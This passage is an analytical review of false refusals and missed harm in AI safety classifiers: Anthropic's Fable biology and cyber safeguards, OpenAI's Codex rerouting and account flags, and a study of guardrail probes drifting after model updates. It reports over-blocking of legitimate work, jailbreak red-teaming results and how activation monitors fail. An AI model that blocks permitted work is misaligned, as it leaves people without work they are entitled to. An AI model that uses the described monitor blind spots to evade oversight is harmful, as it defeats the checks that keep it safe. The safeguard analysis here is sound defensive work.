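The August figure includes fallbacks of every kind. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, likewise describes it as a cut in biology "blocks". But *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 1 announcement of the next version, restates it as classifiers firing 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two claims have different implications for missed harm.

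Suppose the launch classifier triggered 1,000 fallbacks, 200 of them for harmful or dual-use requests that the new policy is still meant to block. Under the September wording, the 800 harmless fallbacks drop by 85%, to 120. If the classifier still catches the other 200, the total is 320, a reduction of 68%. Under the August wording, the total drops by 85%, to 150, so at least 50 of the 200 requests that should fall back would get through.

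An 85% cut in total fallbacks could avoid new leakage only if at most 15% of the launch fallbacks were for requests that the policy still covers. That is quite plausible, because the launch classifier blocked almost everything in biology, and people probably ask a chatbot about their health and homework far more often than about virology. But measuring the share requires people to label a sample of the fallbacks, and Anthropic reports no such audit.

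The body of the August post doesn't describe how the company ran the test. The cleanest method is to run the old and new classifiers on the same stored requests. Comparing live traffic before and after the update would be weaker, because people who had learned in June that Fable 5 wouldn't discuss biology may have stopped asking. The post also gives one figure for all products together, although the reduction probably differed greatly between a chat site used for health questions and a developer platform used by laboratories, and may have been close to zero for a virologist.

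The body of the August post gives no matching number for missed harm. The statement that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" indicates a direction but not a rate. The September announcement describes outside testing of the cyber safeguards by two organizations, plus automated testing by the security company Gray Swan, and reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. For biology, it describes tests of how much the model itself could help a weapons developer. Those tests show how serious a miss could be, but not how often the classifier misses harmful content.

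At launch, Anthropic reported some evidence of this kind for cybersecurity. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, with or without 30 public jailbreaks. Running a similar test on the old and new biology classifiers, with the same requests and expert labels, would have shown whether the 85% came with more leakage. The update very probably removed a large number of false refusals, but outsiders don't know how it affected leakage.

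### September and November: fewer blocks, different rules

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1 with narrower cyber safeguards. It expects Claude Code users to see about 60% fewer interventions per session than under the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it describes the change as 60% fewer false positives.

Part of the reduction comes from a new rule that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's policy did not allow. Fable 5.1 may not develop exploits for them, and requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs still go to an Opus model. Blocking a vulnerability search was therefore correct in August but a false refusal in September.

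Suppose interventions drop from 100 to 40, and 30 of the 60 that disappear were vulnerability searches, which Anthropic now allows. Among the other 70 cases, interventions fall to 40, a 43% reduction that better discrimination could explain. Users benefit equally from both changes, but only the 43% reduction is evidence of a better classifier. Anthropic does not publish how much of the actual reduction came from each.

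The baseline may also make the new version look better than it is. The July classifier had increased false alarms in routine coding. If "previous safeguards" means that classifier, some of the September improvement only reverses the July increase.

The Amazon bypass mostly got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a classifier to stop the bypass technique, but two months later it permitted vulnerability identification. One case in Amazon's report also included code demonstrating an exploit, which the September rules still prohibit. Anthropic would therefore have to relabel any regression set from July before using it to test the September classifier.

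Fable 5.2 followed on November 9, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing across three products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with cyber blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those two categories made up nearly all blocks, cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of them under Fable 5.1, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. Most of the remaining false refusals would then probably affect programmers rather than patients or students.

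Users almost certainly met far fewer fallbacks in November than in June, but the size of the total reduction is uncertain. Multiplying the successive reductions would take 100 biology fallbacks at launch to 15 in August and 9 in November, and 100 cybersecurity fallbacks to 40 and then 16. The resulting totals of 91% and 84% are not measurements, because the September cyber figure covers only sessions in Claude Code, the November figures cover three products, and the August figure may or may not include correct blocks.

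According to press accounts, Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. The accounts report a reduction in blocks but give no rate of missed harm.

### Checking who is asking

Some biology requests can't be classified as harmless or harmful from their text alone. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send identical requests, and a classifier whose only input is the request would have to give both the same score.

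Anthropic vets people and organizations and applies looser safeguards to those that pass. It announced the Life Sciences Verification Program with Fable 5.1. Participants use Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research and development, and all the model's other safeguards stay in place. By September 1, when access to Mythos 5.1 was limited to a set of US organizations, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government. Anthropic's November product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, invites life sciences researchers to apply to use the newer model. A parallel Cyber Verification Program serves security teams.

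Vetting changes *p* in the earlier cost calculation. Suppose people send 10,000 indistinguishable virology requests in a month, ten of them with harmful intent. A classifier can block them all, which produces 9,990 false refusals, or answer them all, including the ten harmful ones. Suppose also that vetted scientists send 8,000 of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones. Answering only the vetted scientists reduces false refusals to 1,990 and still blocks all ten harmful requests, which no threshold or retraining could achieve.

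The program works only if its vetting is very strict. If one of the ten harmful requests comes from someone who has passed the vetting, the program lets through 8,000 legitimate requests and one harmful one. If answering that one does as much harm as 10,000 false refusals, the program is worse than blocking everybody. The case for the program is stronger if a refusal harms a professional more than a casual user, which is likely when the request is part of a drug project. It is also stronger if the operator can catch misuse afterwards. By default, Anthropic requires customers using Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

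Vetting can also turn away legitimate users and let misuse through. A student, an independent researcher or a scientist at a small foreign institute may have a legitimate need but fail to qualify, and a criminal may take over an approved account. The September announcement and the November product page give no figures for rejected applicants or for misuse by approved ones.

The programs can also distort the figures for Fable. Scientists whose requests fell back every day have the strongest reason to apply, and once they move to Mythos, biology fallbacks on Fable drop even if the classifier hasn't changed. If Anthropic measured the 40% reduction in November by comparing live traffic, some of it could have come from scientists leaving. Running both versions of the classifier on the same requests would avoid this problem.

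## Wrongly rerouted programmers: OpenAI's cyber classifier in Codex

Four months before Anthropic launched Fable 5 with its visible fallbacks, OpenAI began rerouting suspicious requests in Codex to a less capable model, at first often without telling the user. Codex is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. OpenAI released a new model for Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that tests could not rule out that the model was able to automate serious cyberattacks. OpenAI therefore treated it as "High" in cybersecurity, a level that calls for extra safeguards under its rules on dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access through its programming interface (API), which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

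### From one flag to a restricted account

The system card divides cybersecurity content into low-risk dual use (such as educational material that could also help an attacker), high-risk dual use (such as large-scale scanning or automated vulnerability research) and harmful actions (such as stealing credentials from someone else's system). The safeguards work in four steps.

1. A fast topical classifier decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity at all. OpenAI set its threshold to catch at least 90% of such content in a test set that represents production traffic.
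2. If it does, a slower reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which of the categories it belongs to, if any.
3. The system can then send high-risk traffic to a weaker model, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for developers, identifies as GPT-5.2.
4. Flags also count as strikes against the account. After automated analysis, and human review in some high-risk cases, OpenAI may warn the user, restrict the account's access to advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. People who often use high-risk dual-use functions must verify their identity to keep them.

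OpenAI tested the reasoning model on borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, all labelled by cybersecurity experts. The model caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, with a precision of 37.1%. For answers, recall was 88.8% and precision 24.1%, so about three of every four answers it flagged were low-risk or harmless. These figures do not carry over to live traffic, because the test set was deliberately difficult. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous activity and that the system will sometimes block low-risk work. It also warns that false positives fill the review queues and can delay the detection of real attackers.

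Some reroutes that users consider mistaken are correct under OpenAI's written policy, as with biology questions under Fable 5's launch policy. For example, a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems and report the weaknesses, does high-risk dual-use work every day.

### How flags add up

Suppose that the false-positive rate is 0.1% per request and a programmer makes 1,000 harmless requests, which at 50 a day takes 20 working days. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

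1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%.

The chance of three or more is about 8%. A rate that looks negligible per request therefore affects most heavy users within a month.

But errors are not independent for someone who works in security. Requests from the same project share vocabulary, file names and tools, so whatever made the classifier misread one request is likely to make it misread the next. Rewording and resending a blocked request can also add another flag. The table uses invented figures to compare two services with an average false-positive rate of 0.1%. Every user has the same rate in the first service, while a small group of security workers has a much higher rate in the second.

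| 100,000 users, 1,000 harmless requests each | Everyone at 0.1% | Mixed service: 99,000 ordinary programmers at 0.05% | Mixed service: 1,000 security workers at 5.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average false flags per user | 1 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| Accounts with five or more | about 360 | about 17 | 1,000 |

The 63% figure is too high for most programmers in the mixed service and far too low for the security workers. If the operator restricts an account after five flags, it restricts every security worker and almost nobody else. OpenAI says its own limits vary by product, but it does not publish them.

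Restricting accounts also multiplies the errors. If the system rerouted an account's next 1,000 requests after five flags, the mixed service would reroute about a million harmless requests, ten times the number of false flags. Many would be ordinary tasks, such as changing the color of a button, that the classifier had never flagged. An audit of the classifier alone would miss these rerouted requests.

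The argument for counting flags by account is that attackers usually need several attempts. If errors were independent, a monitor with a recall of 77.8% would miss all of five harmful prompts about 0.05% of the time (0.222^5). But here too errors are not independent, because a jailbreak that gets past the monitor once may well do so again. Account limits therefore work least well against an attacker with a reliable jailbreak, and the harmless users they affect most are those whose work keeps triggering the same mistake.

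### The complaints of February 2026

Within a week of the launch, users were complaining about wrong reroutes. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, a paying Codex user said the service had suddenly become much slower one afternoon and begun to feel different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that a response of February 12 had come from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The post linked to issue 11561 on Codex's public bug tracker. The user later added that the rerouting had come back even after identity verification.

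On OpenAI's forum, a participant in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of taking the model away from users through "false triggers about cybersecurity". The same participant quoted what appears to be a message from OpenAI staff about plans to notify users in all Codex products when these checks rerouted them. OpenAI confirms on its Cyber Safety page that at first only a test version of the command-line program had such notices, and that the other versions were to follow within days. OpenAI also acknowledges there that the system may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

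It is much less clear how many people OpenAI wrongly rerouted, and why. On its Cyber Safety page, OpenAI says it expects the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but the page gives no number of users, no cause for the February complaints and no date for a repair. Some users attributed the problem to a bug that OpenAI soon fixed. A rerouted programmer couldn't tell whether the cause was a software fault, a threshold set too low or a broad policy, but each needs a different remedy. The log line in the Hacker News post shows which model answered, but not the reason for the switch.

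### Turning a complaint into a label

OpenAI tells users that API request logs show the name of the model that responded, so programmers who suspect they were rerouted can check. OpenAI also asks them to report wrong reroutes through the "/feedback" command in Codex.

A good user report lets the company find the exact decision. In its later help page on safety checks, OpenAI asks users who are repeatedly blocked to send the message they saw, the model, the time and time zone, the request ID if they have one, and a short description of the task. If the company has logged the scores, staff can use the ID to look up the classifier's version, score and threshold, then compare the request with the policy. The request can serve as a training example or join the regression set only after staff confirm the error, since an attacker can also claim that a request was authorized.

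Warnings about a whole account are much less useful for this. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a Codex user asks which request triggered the warning and which policy that request broke, because the email did not make this clear. Without those details, a user can only deny wrongdoing, not point to the mistaken decision.

Users sometimes report a symptom without suspecting that a safeguard caused it. When people complained that their Codex usage allowance was running out too quickly, OpenAI traced some of the reports to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly limited certain accounts. Those systems are separate from the cyber classifier, but the case shows that investigating complaints about speed or quality can uncover classification errors.

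The public tracker also shows which kinds of work users believe the classifier wrongly flags. Vaughan, in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, lists issues that users filed up to July 2026, with titles that mention "routine sysadmin/devops work", "normal local repo maintenance" and "authorized defensive local-repo work". These are the users' own descriptions, and nobody outside OpenAI can check them against the policy. Still, several similar complaints are a good reason to sample and label flagged system-administration work.

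### Whose errors go unreported

Filing a report on the tracker takes some skill. The Hacker News user knew how to turn on detailed logs, read them and find the relevant issue, which a beginner building a first website probably could not do. Security professionals also have more reason to suspect a cyber classifier. Suppose the system wrongly reroutes 200 requests from experts and 800 from everyone else. If experts report one error in five and the others report one in 100, OpenAI receives 40 reports from experts and eight from the rest. Experts then file 83% of the reports but experience only 20% of the errors.

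If the operator retrained on those 48 reports alone, the classifier would mostly learn to allow the kind of work experts do. The errors that affect beginners might persist while complaints fell sharply.

Since users almost never report leakage, OpenAI relied on red-teaming to find it. In one campaign, testers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the reasoning model should have blocked. They submitted 279 reports, and experts confirmed 132 of them, or one missed harm for about every 16 hours of work. In another campaign of 1,375 hours, testers found six universal jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. Given up to 200 attempts per request, it succeeded on about 78% of the prohibited requests OpenAI supplied.

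OpenAI plans to use the confirmed misses as a test set for later versions of the reasoning model, though it notes that some labels may need correcting first because they follow an earlier version of the policy. The misses also help balance user reports. Nearly every valid complaint about a reroute is a reason to make the classifier more lenient, so an operator who tuned it on complaints alone would keep loosening it without seeing what it missed.

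### Trusted Access for Cyber

Programmers who lost GPT-5.3-Codex could get it back by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that OpenAI launched on the same day as the model. Individuals verify their identity on a website, and companies can apply for a whole team. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies the program by noting that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from someone repairing a program or planning to attack it. The program covers penetration testing, malware analysis and similar work. Members who frequently seek help with harmful actions can still lose access.

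Verification makes users easier to hold responsible and hinders banned users from returning under another name, though it does not prove good intentions. It also burdens people whom the classifier misjudged. A user in the forum thread *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud* objected to having to provide a government ID and a selfie video on top of paying $2,400 a year. According to the title of one issue in Vaughan's list, false flags had blocked the verification process.

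Verification also doesn't correct the classifier. A web developer who verifies after a false flag gets the model back, but the classifier will misclassify the next developer's work in the same way. If the developer doesn't also file a report, OpenAI may never learn that the flag was wrong. OpenAI said on its Cyber Safety page that it wanted very few users to need the program and planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases.

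### Extra checks instead of a silent switch

By June 2026, users could no longer choose either model in Codex with a ChatGPT subscription, according to an OpenAI forum thread in which KenkoGeek (2026) asked for GPT-5.3-Codex back. OpenAI describes a different procedure for the newer GPT-5.6 models. When the system flags a request, Codex shows a notice that an additional safety check is running. If the answer passes, the user gets it from the chosen model after a delay. Otherwise, Codex shows a message that it can't display the content. Codex does not switch models automatically, but it may offer a retry with the faster, less capable GPT-5.6 Luna while the check runs.

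This makes a false alarm less harmful if the additional check corrects it, since the user waits longer but the answer is no worse. If the check makes the same mistake, the user is worse off than under the February design, which at least returned an answer from GPT-5.2.

Flags still accumulate on an account, so after many potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI can run the additional check on every request the account sends to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, whatever the topic. The measure is temporary, but new flags can extend it. OpenAI has therefore only partly carried out its February plan to move to request-level checks. A security worker whose requests are harmless may keep the chosen model but wait longer for every answer. A thumbs-down on a response sends feedback to OpenAI but does not immediately lift the account-level checks.

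Developers who use the API face stricter account measures. When suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the affected models, and requests then return an error with the code "cyber_policy". If a customer gives each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, the whole organization can lose access because of one person's activity. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* still described the safeguards as "being calibrated" and gave no false-positive rate.

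For organizations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, the system also blocks individual requests, presumably because there is less stored material to review later.

Trusted Access has split into tiers. Approval for the Daybreak Blue tier applies only to a particular person or service, project, model and product, and Daybreak Red requires separate approval. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reports that accounts also need a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in.

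An API customer who believes a restriction is wrong can ask support to lift it before a seven-day period ends. Some customers will wait out the week instead, and unless OpenAI reviews their cases anyway, the people who retrain the classifier won't learn about these false flags.

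## When the model changes under a fixed threshold

Companies replace their models often, as Anthropic did twice with Claude Fable in 2026. A probe, such as the one in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, reads the activations of one particular model, so replacing that model changes the probe's scores. If the operator keeps the old probe and threshold, the guardrail may flag far more harmless prompts than intended, or far fewer harmful ones.

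In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model without changing the probe or the threshold. In 11 of 18 tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, while AUROC hardly changed.

### Freezing the probe and replacing the model

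Each update in the study is a pair of public models of the same size, such as Mistral 7B and the chat model its developer trained from it. Shire and Kim followed four steps for each pair.

1. They ran the older model on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and recorded the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the prompt. On these they trained five versions (seeds) of a probe, each on a different 80% of the prompts.
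2. They scored a separate set of harmless prompts and set the threshold *T* at the lowest score that no more than 1% of them reached.
3. They replaced the older model with the newer one and left the probe and *T* alone.
4. They ran further harmless and harmful prompts through both models and compared the shares that scored at or above *T*.

With 1,000 harmless prompts in step 2, *T* sits near the tenth-highest score, so it depends heavily on which prompts are in the set. Shire and Kim therefore split the harmless prompts at random 1,000 times, each time setting *T* on one part and testing it on the other, and averaged the results. They count a guardrail as damaged if its false-positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

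The first phase covers seven updates. Six turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model, and the seventh goes from the base model Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B. All seven are tested on prompts from Aegis 2.0, a public safety dataset, and two are also tested on a second dataset, WildGuardMix, for a total of nine test cells. The second phase adds nine cells from nine updates, all tested on WildGuardMix. Most of these updates go from one chat model to its successor, or from one stage of a chat model's training to the next.

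### Fifteen times the false positives

In the first phase, the false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the 9 cells. In the second phase, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in 1. The table shows 7 of the 18 cells.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat (Aegis 2.0) | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
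| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Tulu 3 8B, last stage of chat training | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

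In the worst case, at the top of the table, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is an average over the shuffles, so it differs from 15.12 / 1.01. AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more than that.

Wherever false positives at least doubled, the guardrail also caught more harmful prompts, because the update had raised their scores too. After the Mistral chat update, false positives fell to about an eighteenth of their old rate, but the guardrail missed almost two thirds of the harmful prompts, up from a quarter. An operator who tracked only harms caught in the first case, or only false refusals in the second, would think the guardrail had improved. AUROC fell slightly in both Mistral cells, so the change in AUROC does not show which type of error increased.

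The extra false positives are concentrated among safe prompts that only sound dangerous. After the Mistral base-to-chat update, a probe at one middle layer flagged 48.0% of the 250 such prompts in XSTest, up from 5.3%. False positives on these prompts can rise even when the overall rate changes little. Between two versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, the guardrail's false-positive rate rose by a factor of only 1.2 on WildGuardMix but 2.2 on the XSTest prompts.

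Different hardware does not explain the changes. When Shire and Kim ran the same model on two types of GPU, the false-positive rate differed by less than 0.3% in relative terms.

A looser target makes large relative changes in the false positive rate less common, but the absolute increase in false refusals can be larger. With *T* set for 5% false positives, the rate at least doubled in only 5 of the 18 cells and fell to half or less in one. In the Llama 3 to 3.1 update, for example, the rate rose by a factor of 3.2 at the 1% target and 1.8 at the 5% target. That is an extra 2.2 false refusals per hundred harmless prompts at the 1% target (from 1% to 3.2%) and an extra 4 at the 5% target (from 5% to 9%).

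### How far the damage counts carry over

The first phase had more damage, but the experiment can't show why, because the phases differ in both the kind of update and the prompt format. Prompts were raw text in the first phase and almost always in the model's chat format in the second. The direction of the damage also depends on where the probe reads. Shire and Kim repeated the second phase with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, instead of an average over the user's words. With these probes, the false-positive rate doubled in none of the nine cells and fell to half or less in three, although the probes sometimes used a different layer as well.

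They also chose doubling and halving as the limits after seeing the first scores. Four of the ten increases are so close to a factor of two that a different shuffle could move them across the limit. The large changes, such as those in the Mistral and Gemma updates, do not depend on the exact limit.

All the models are public and have at most about 9 billion parameters, and Shire and Kim built the guardrails themselves. They assume that a company would leave the threshold unchanged when it replaces the model, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

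In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim tested the effect of what the new model had learned by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on several datasets, with the same number of training steps for each. After 25 steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for teaching safe answers. Further training did not make either worse. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves the activations of harmless prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful. This is tentative, because there was only one training run per dataset, but it would mean that even a brief update intended to make a model safer can cause its guardrail to over-refuse.

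### Why AUROC stays the same

Suppose a probe's scores for harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so 1% of these prompts reach a threshold of 2.33. If an update raises every score by 0.5 and the threshold stays the same, any harmless prompt that used to score at least 1.83 now reaches it, so the share rises from 1% to 3.4%.

| | All scores 0.5 lower | No change | All scores 0.5 higher |
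|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.24% | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| Harmful prompts caught | 57% | 75% | 88% |
| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

AUROC depends only on which of two prompts scores higher, and adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change that.

Real updates also stretch or squeeze the scores. Shire and Kim's two-moment model therefore uses both the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Call these *μ₀* and *σ₀* before the update, and *μ₁* and *σ₁* after it. For a harmless prompt that used to score *x*, the model gives

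new score = *μ₁* + (*x* − *μ₀*) × *σ₁* / *σ₀*.

The modelled false-positive rate is the share of these new scores at or above *T*. In the example, suppose the update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.2. A prompt then reaches the threshold if its old score was at least (2.33 − 0.3) / 1.2 = 1.69, which is true of 4.6% of harmless prompts. Raising the mean alone would have given 2.1%.

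Before scoring the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded a prediction that the model would come within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in at least 80% of 63 cells (nine updates at seven layers each). It did so in 90.5%, compared with 73.0% for a version that used only the mean. Many of these cells hardly moved, which makes them easy to predict. Among the 22 that did move, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%. The spread therefore matters, but some of the change comes from neither the mean nor the spread.

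The model explains a change after the fact, because its new mean and standard deviation come from the same prompts as the false-positive rate it reproduces.

When Shire and Kim trained fresh probes on the updated models, AUROC differed from that of the frozen probes by a median of only 0.002. The old direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones about as well, which confirms that most of the damage came from the scores moving relative to the threshold *T*.

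### Two ways to check a probe after an update

An operator can adapt the two-moment model into a warning that needs no new labels, which Shire and Kim call the estimated-rate check. The operator runs the stored harmless prompts that originally set *T* through the new model and computes the mean and standard deviation of their scores. If *Z* follows the standard bell curve, the estimated change in the false-positive rate is

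*G* = P(*Z* ≥ (*T* − *μ₁*) / *σ₁*) / P(*Z* ≥ (*T* − *μ₀*) / *σ₀*),

averaged over the five probes. The check raises an alarm if *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the last example *G* is 4.6% / 1%, or 4.6. The prompts behind *G* are separate from those on which Shire and Kim measure the real rate, so this tests whether the check would work for an operator.

They compared it with a check on AUROC, based on criteria from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*. Duan's criteria are:

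- a probe is eligible for the test if its AUROC before the update is at least 0.75;
- it has a "big drop" if its AUROC falls by 0.05 or more;
- it has an "operational failure" if its AUROC after the update is below 0.70.

By these criteria, none of the 18 cells had become stale. Shire and Kim then tried several checks on 156 cells, the first-phase tests repeated at many layers. On average, about 103 of these cells were damaged.

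| Check | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule: big drop or operational failure | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated-rate check | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counting stored harmless prompts at or above *T* | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test responds to any difference between the old and new score distributions, so it raises many alarms about changes that hardly affect the top 1% of scores.

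Simple counting works about as well as the formula, but with 1,000 stored prompts and a 1% target it relies on about ten of them. By chance alone, that number will often be as low as seven or as high as thirteen. The formula uses all 1,000 scores, and when Shire and Kim cut the set to 200 prompts, it ranked cells by damage better than counting did. However, the formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, and real scores may not do so at the far end of the distribution, which determines the false-positive rate. In the Qwen2.5 update an average of about three layers were damaged, and the check found one. An operator with enough stored prompts can run both checks with almost no extra work.

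### Four repairs without new labels

The most direct repair is to re-set *T* on harmless prompts scored with the new model, as Bista and colleagues recommend after any update. Doing this with the stored prompts brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine first-phase cells. It requires running 1,000 prompts through the new model once, so the operator must have kept the prompts and not just their old scores.

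The stored prompts must also resemble the harmless traffic that the guardrail screens. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper, under review at the same time as theirs, that re-set thresholds with a 5% target. It found that this worked only with harmless prompts from the population on which the original threshold had been validated. Prompts stored last year may therefore give a precise result that doesn't apply to current traffic.

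*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), a computer security paper, extends the same idea to every threshold at once. At each release, the method uses harmless samples to convert the detector's raw scores into false-positive rates. A customer can then block at 0.1%, raise an alert at 1% and escalate at 10%, and keep those settings when the raw scores change. This would suit a guardrail with two thresholds, such as a cascade.

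Re-setting *T* restores the false-positive rate but may not restore the old detection rate. In the first Mistral cell, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update. With the threshold frozen, it caught 79.1% afterwards, but with 15% false positives. Once Shire and Kim re-set *T*, the probe caught 35.1%, slightly less than at the start. On WildGuardMix, the same update lowered detection from 71.3% to 62.6%.

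Suppose that, in the invented scores, an update leaves the harmful prompts' scores unchanged but increases the standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores from 1 to 1.2. The threshold must then rise from 2.33 to 2.79 to keep false positives at 1%, which reduces detection from 75% to 58%. AUROC falls only from 0.983 to 0.973, because it averages over all possible thresholds, while detection at a 1% target depends on the highest-scoring harmless prompts. Duan found the same pattern in probes that detect high-stakes situations: the probes' AUROC fell by a median of 0.014, but the share of positive cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. An operator needs labelled harmful prompts to measure this loss, but can reuse old ones.

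An operator without stored harmless prompts can use unlabelled traffic instead. If 1.39% of traffic reached the old threshold, the operator chooses a threshold for the new model that 1.39% also reaches. This kept the false-positive rate between 0.98 and 1.09 times its target, as long as the harmful share of traffic stayed at 1%.

This repair fails badly when the harmful share of traffic changes. A probe that catches 40% of harmful prompts and flags 1% of harmless ones flags 1.39% of traffic when 1% of prompts are harmful. If the harmful share rises to 5% and the operator still flags only 1.39% of traffic, the probe can catch at most 1.39 / 5, or 28%, of harmful prompts, down from 40%, even with no false positives. In Shire and Kim's tests of this case on Aegis 2.0, it caught 20% to 23%.

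Restandardizing keeps *T* fixed and corrects the probe's input. Before the probe adds up the activations, it subtracts each one's mean over the training prompts and divides by its standard deviation. The operator can recompute these statistics with the new model. Recomputing them on the original training prompts, half of which were harmful, brought the false-positive rate to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. When they were recomputed on traffic that was 1% harmful, the rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on Aegis 2.0 and over 20 times on WildGuardMix. Using this traffic was worse than no repair in eight of nine cells.

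The cause is the mix of prompts. In the half-harmful training set, the mean lies midway between the harmful and harmless prompts, so harmless prompts fall below it. Live traffic is nearly all harmless, so its mean lies close to the typical harmless prompt. Subtracting this lower mean raises all the harmless scores towards the threshold.

To realign a probe, the operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones, which the old probe then reads. Duan tested this on 111 probes that needed repair and counted all of them as repaired, because each had regained at least half of its lost AUROC or was back above 0.70. Neither criterion depends on the probe's decision threshold. In Shire and Kim's first phase, realignment preserved AUROC but left the false-positive rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5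 in all nine cells with a map fitted by ridge regression and in six of nine with a map restricted to a rotation. An operator who realigns a probe therefore still has to check the false-positive rate and may have to re-set *T*.

Contaminated reference data can undo a repair, so the operator has to control who can add to it.

### Updates that also damage the ranking

Resetting a threshold can't help much when the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Duan froze probes for four purposes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and found many such cases across 2,520 tests. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a big drop in AUROC in only 1.9% of tests and no operational failures. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, caused a big drop in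 43% of tests, and the figure rose to 54% when LoRA was applied to a quantized model. About one in seven of the fine-tuning tests ended in operational failure.

The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Probes for private information had big drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones that resemble them. Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC. The updated models still contained the information, but the old probes' directions no longer matched it.

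*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports similar losses. Ordinary probes lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUROC after Qwen2.5 3B was fine-tuned on refusals, while quantization alone had little effect. The loss stayed below 0.05 on average when the probe used anchored representations, which describe each prompt by its similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts.

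In Shire and Kim's own fine-tuning runs, the median loss was about 0.009. They used a different model, dataset and amount of training, and they can't say which difference explains the gap. Their finding that AUROC misses nearly all the damage therefore holds for the updates they tested, but other updates may damage the ranking badly.

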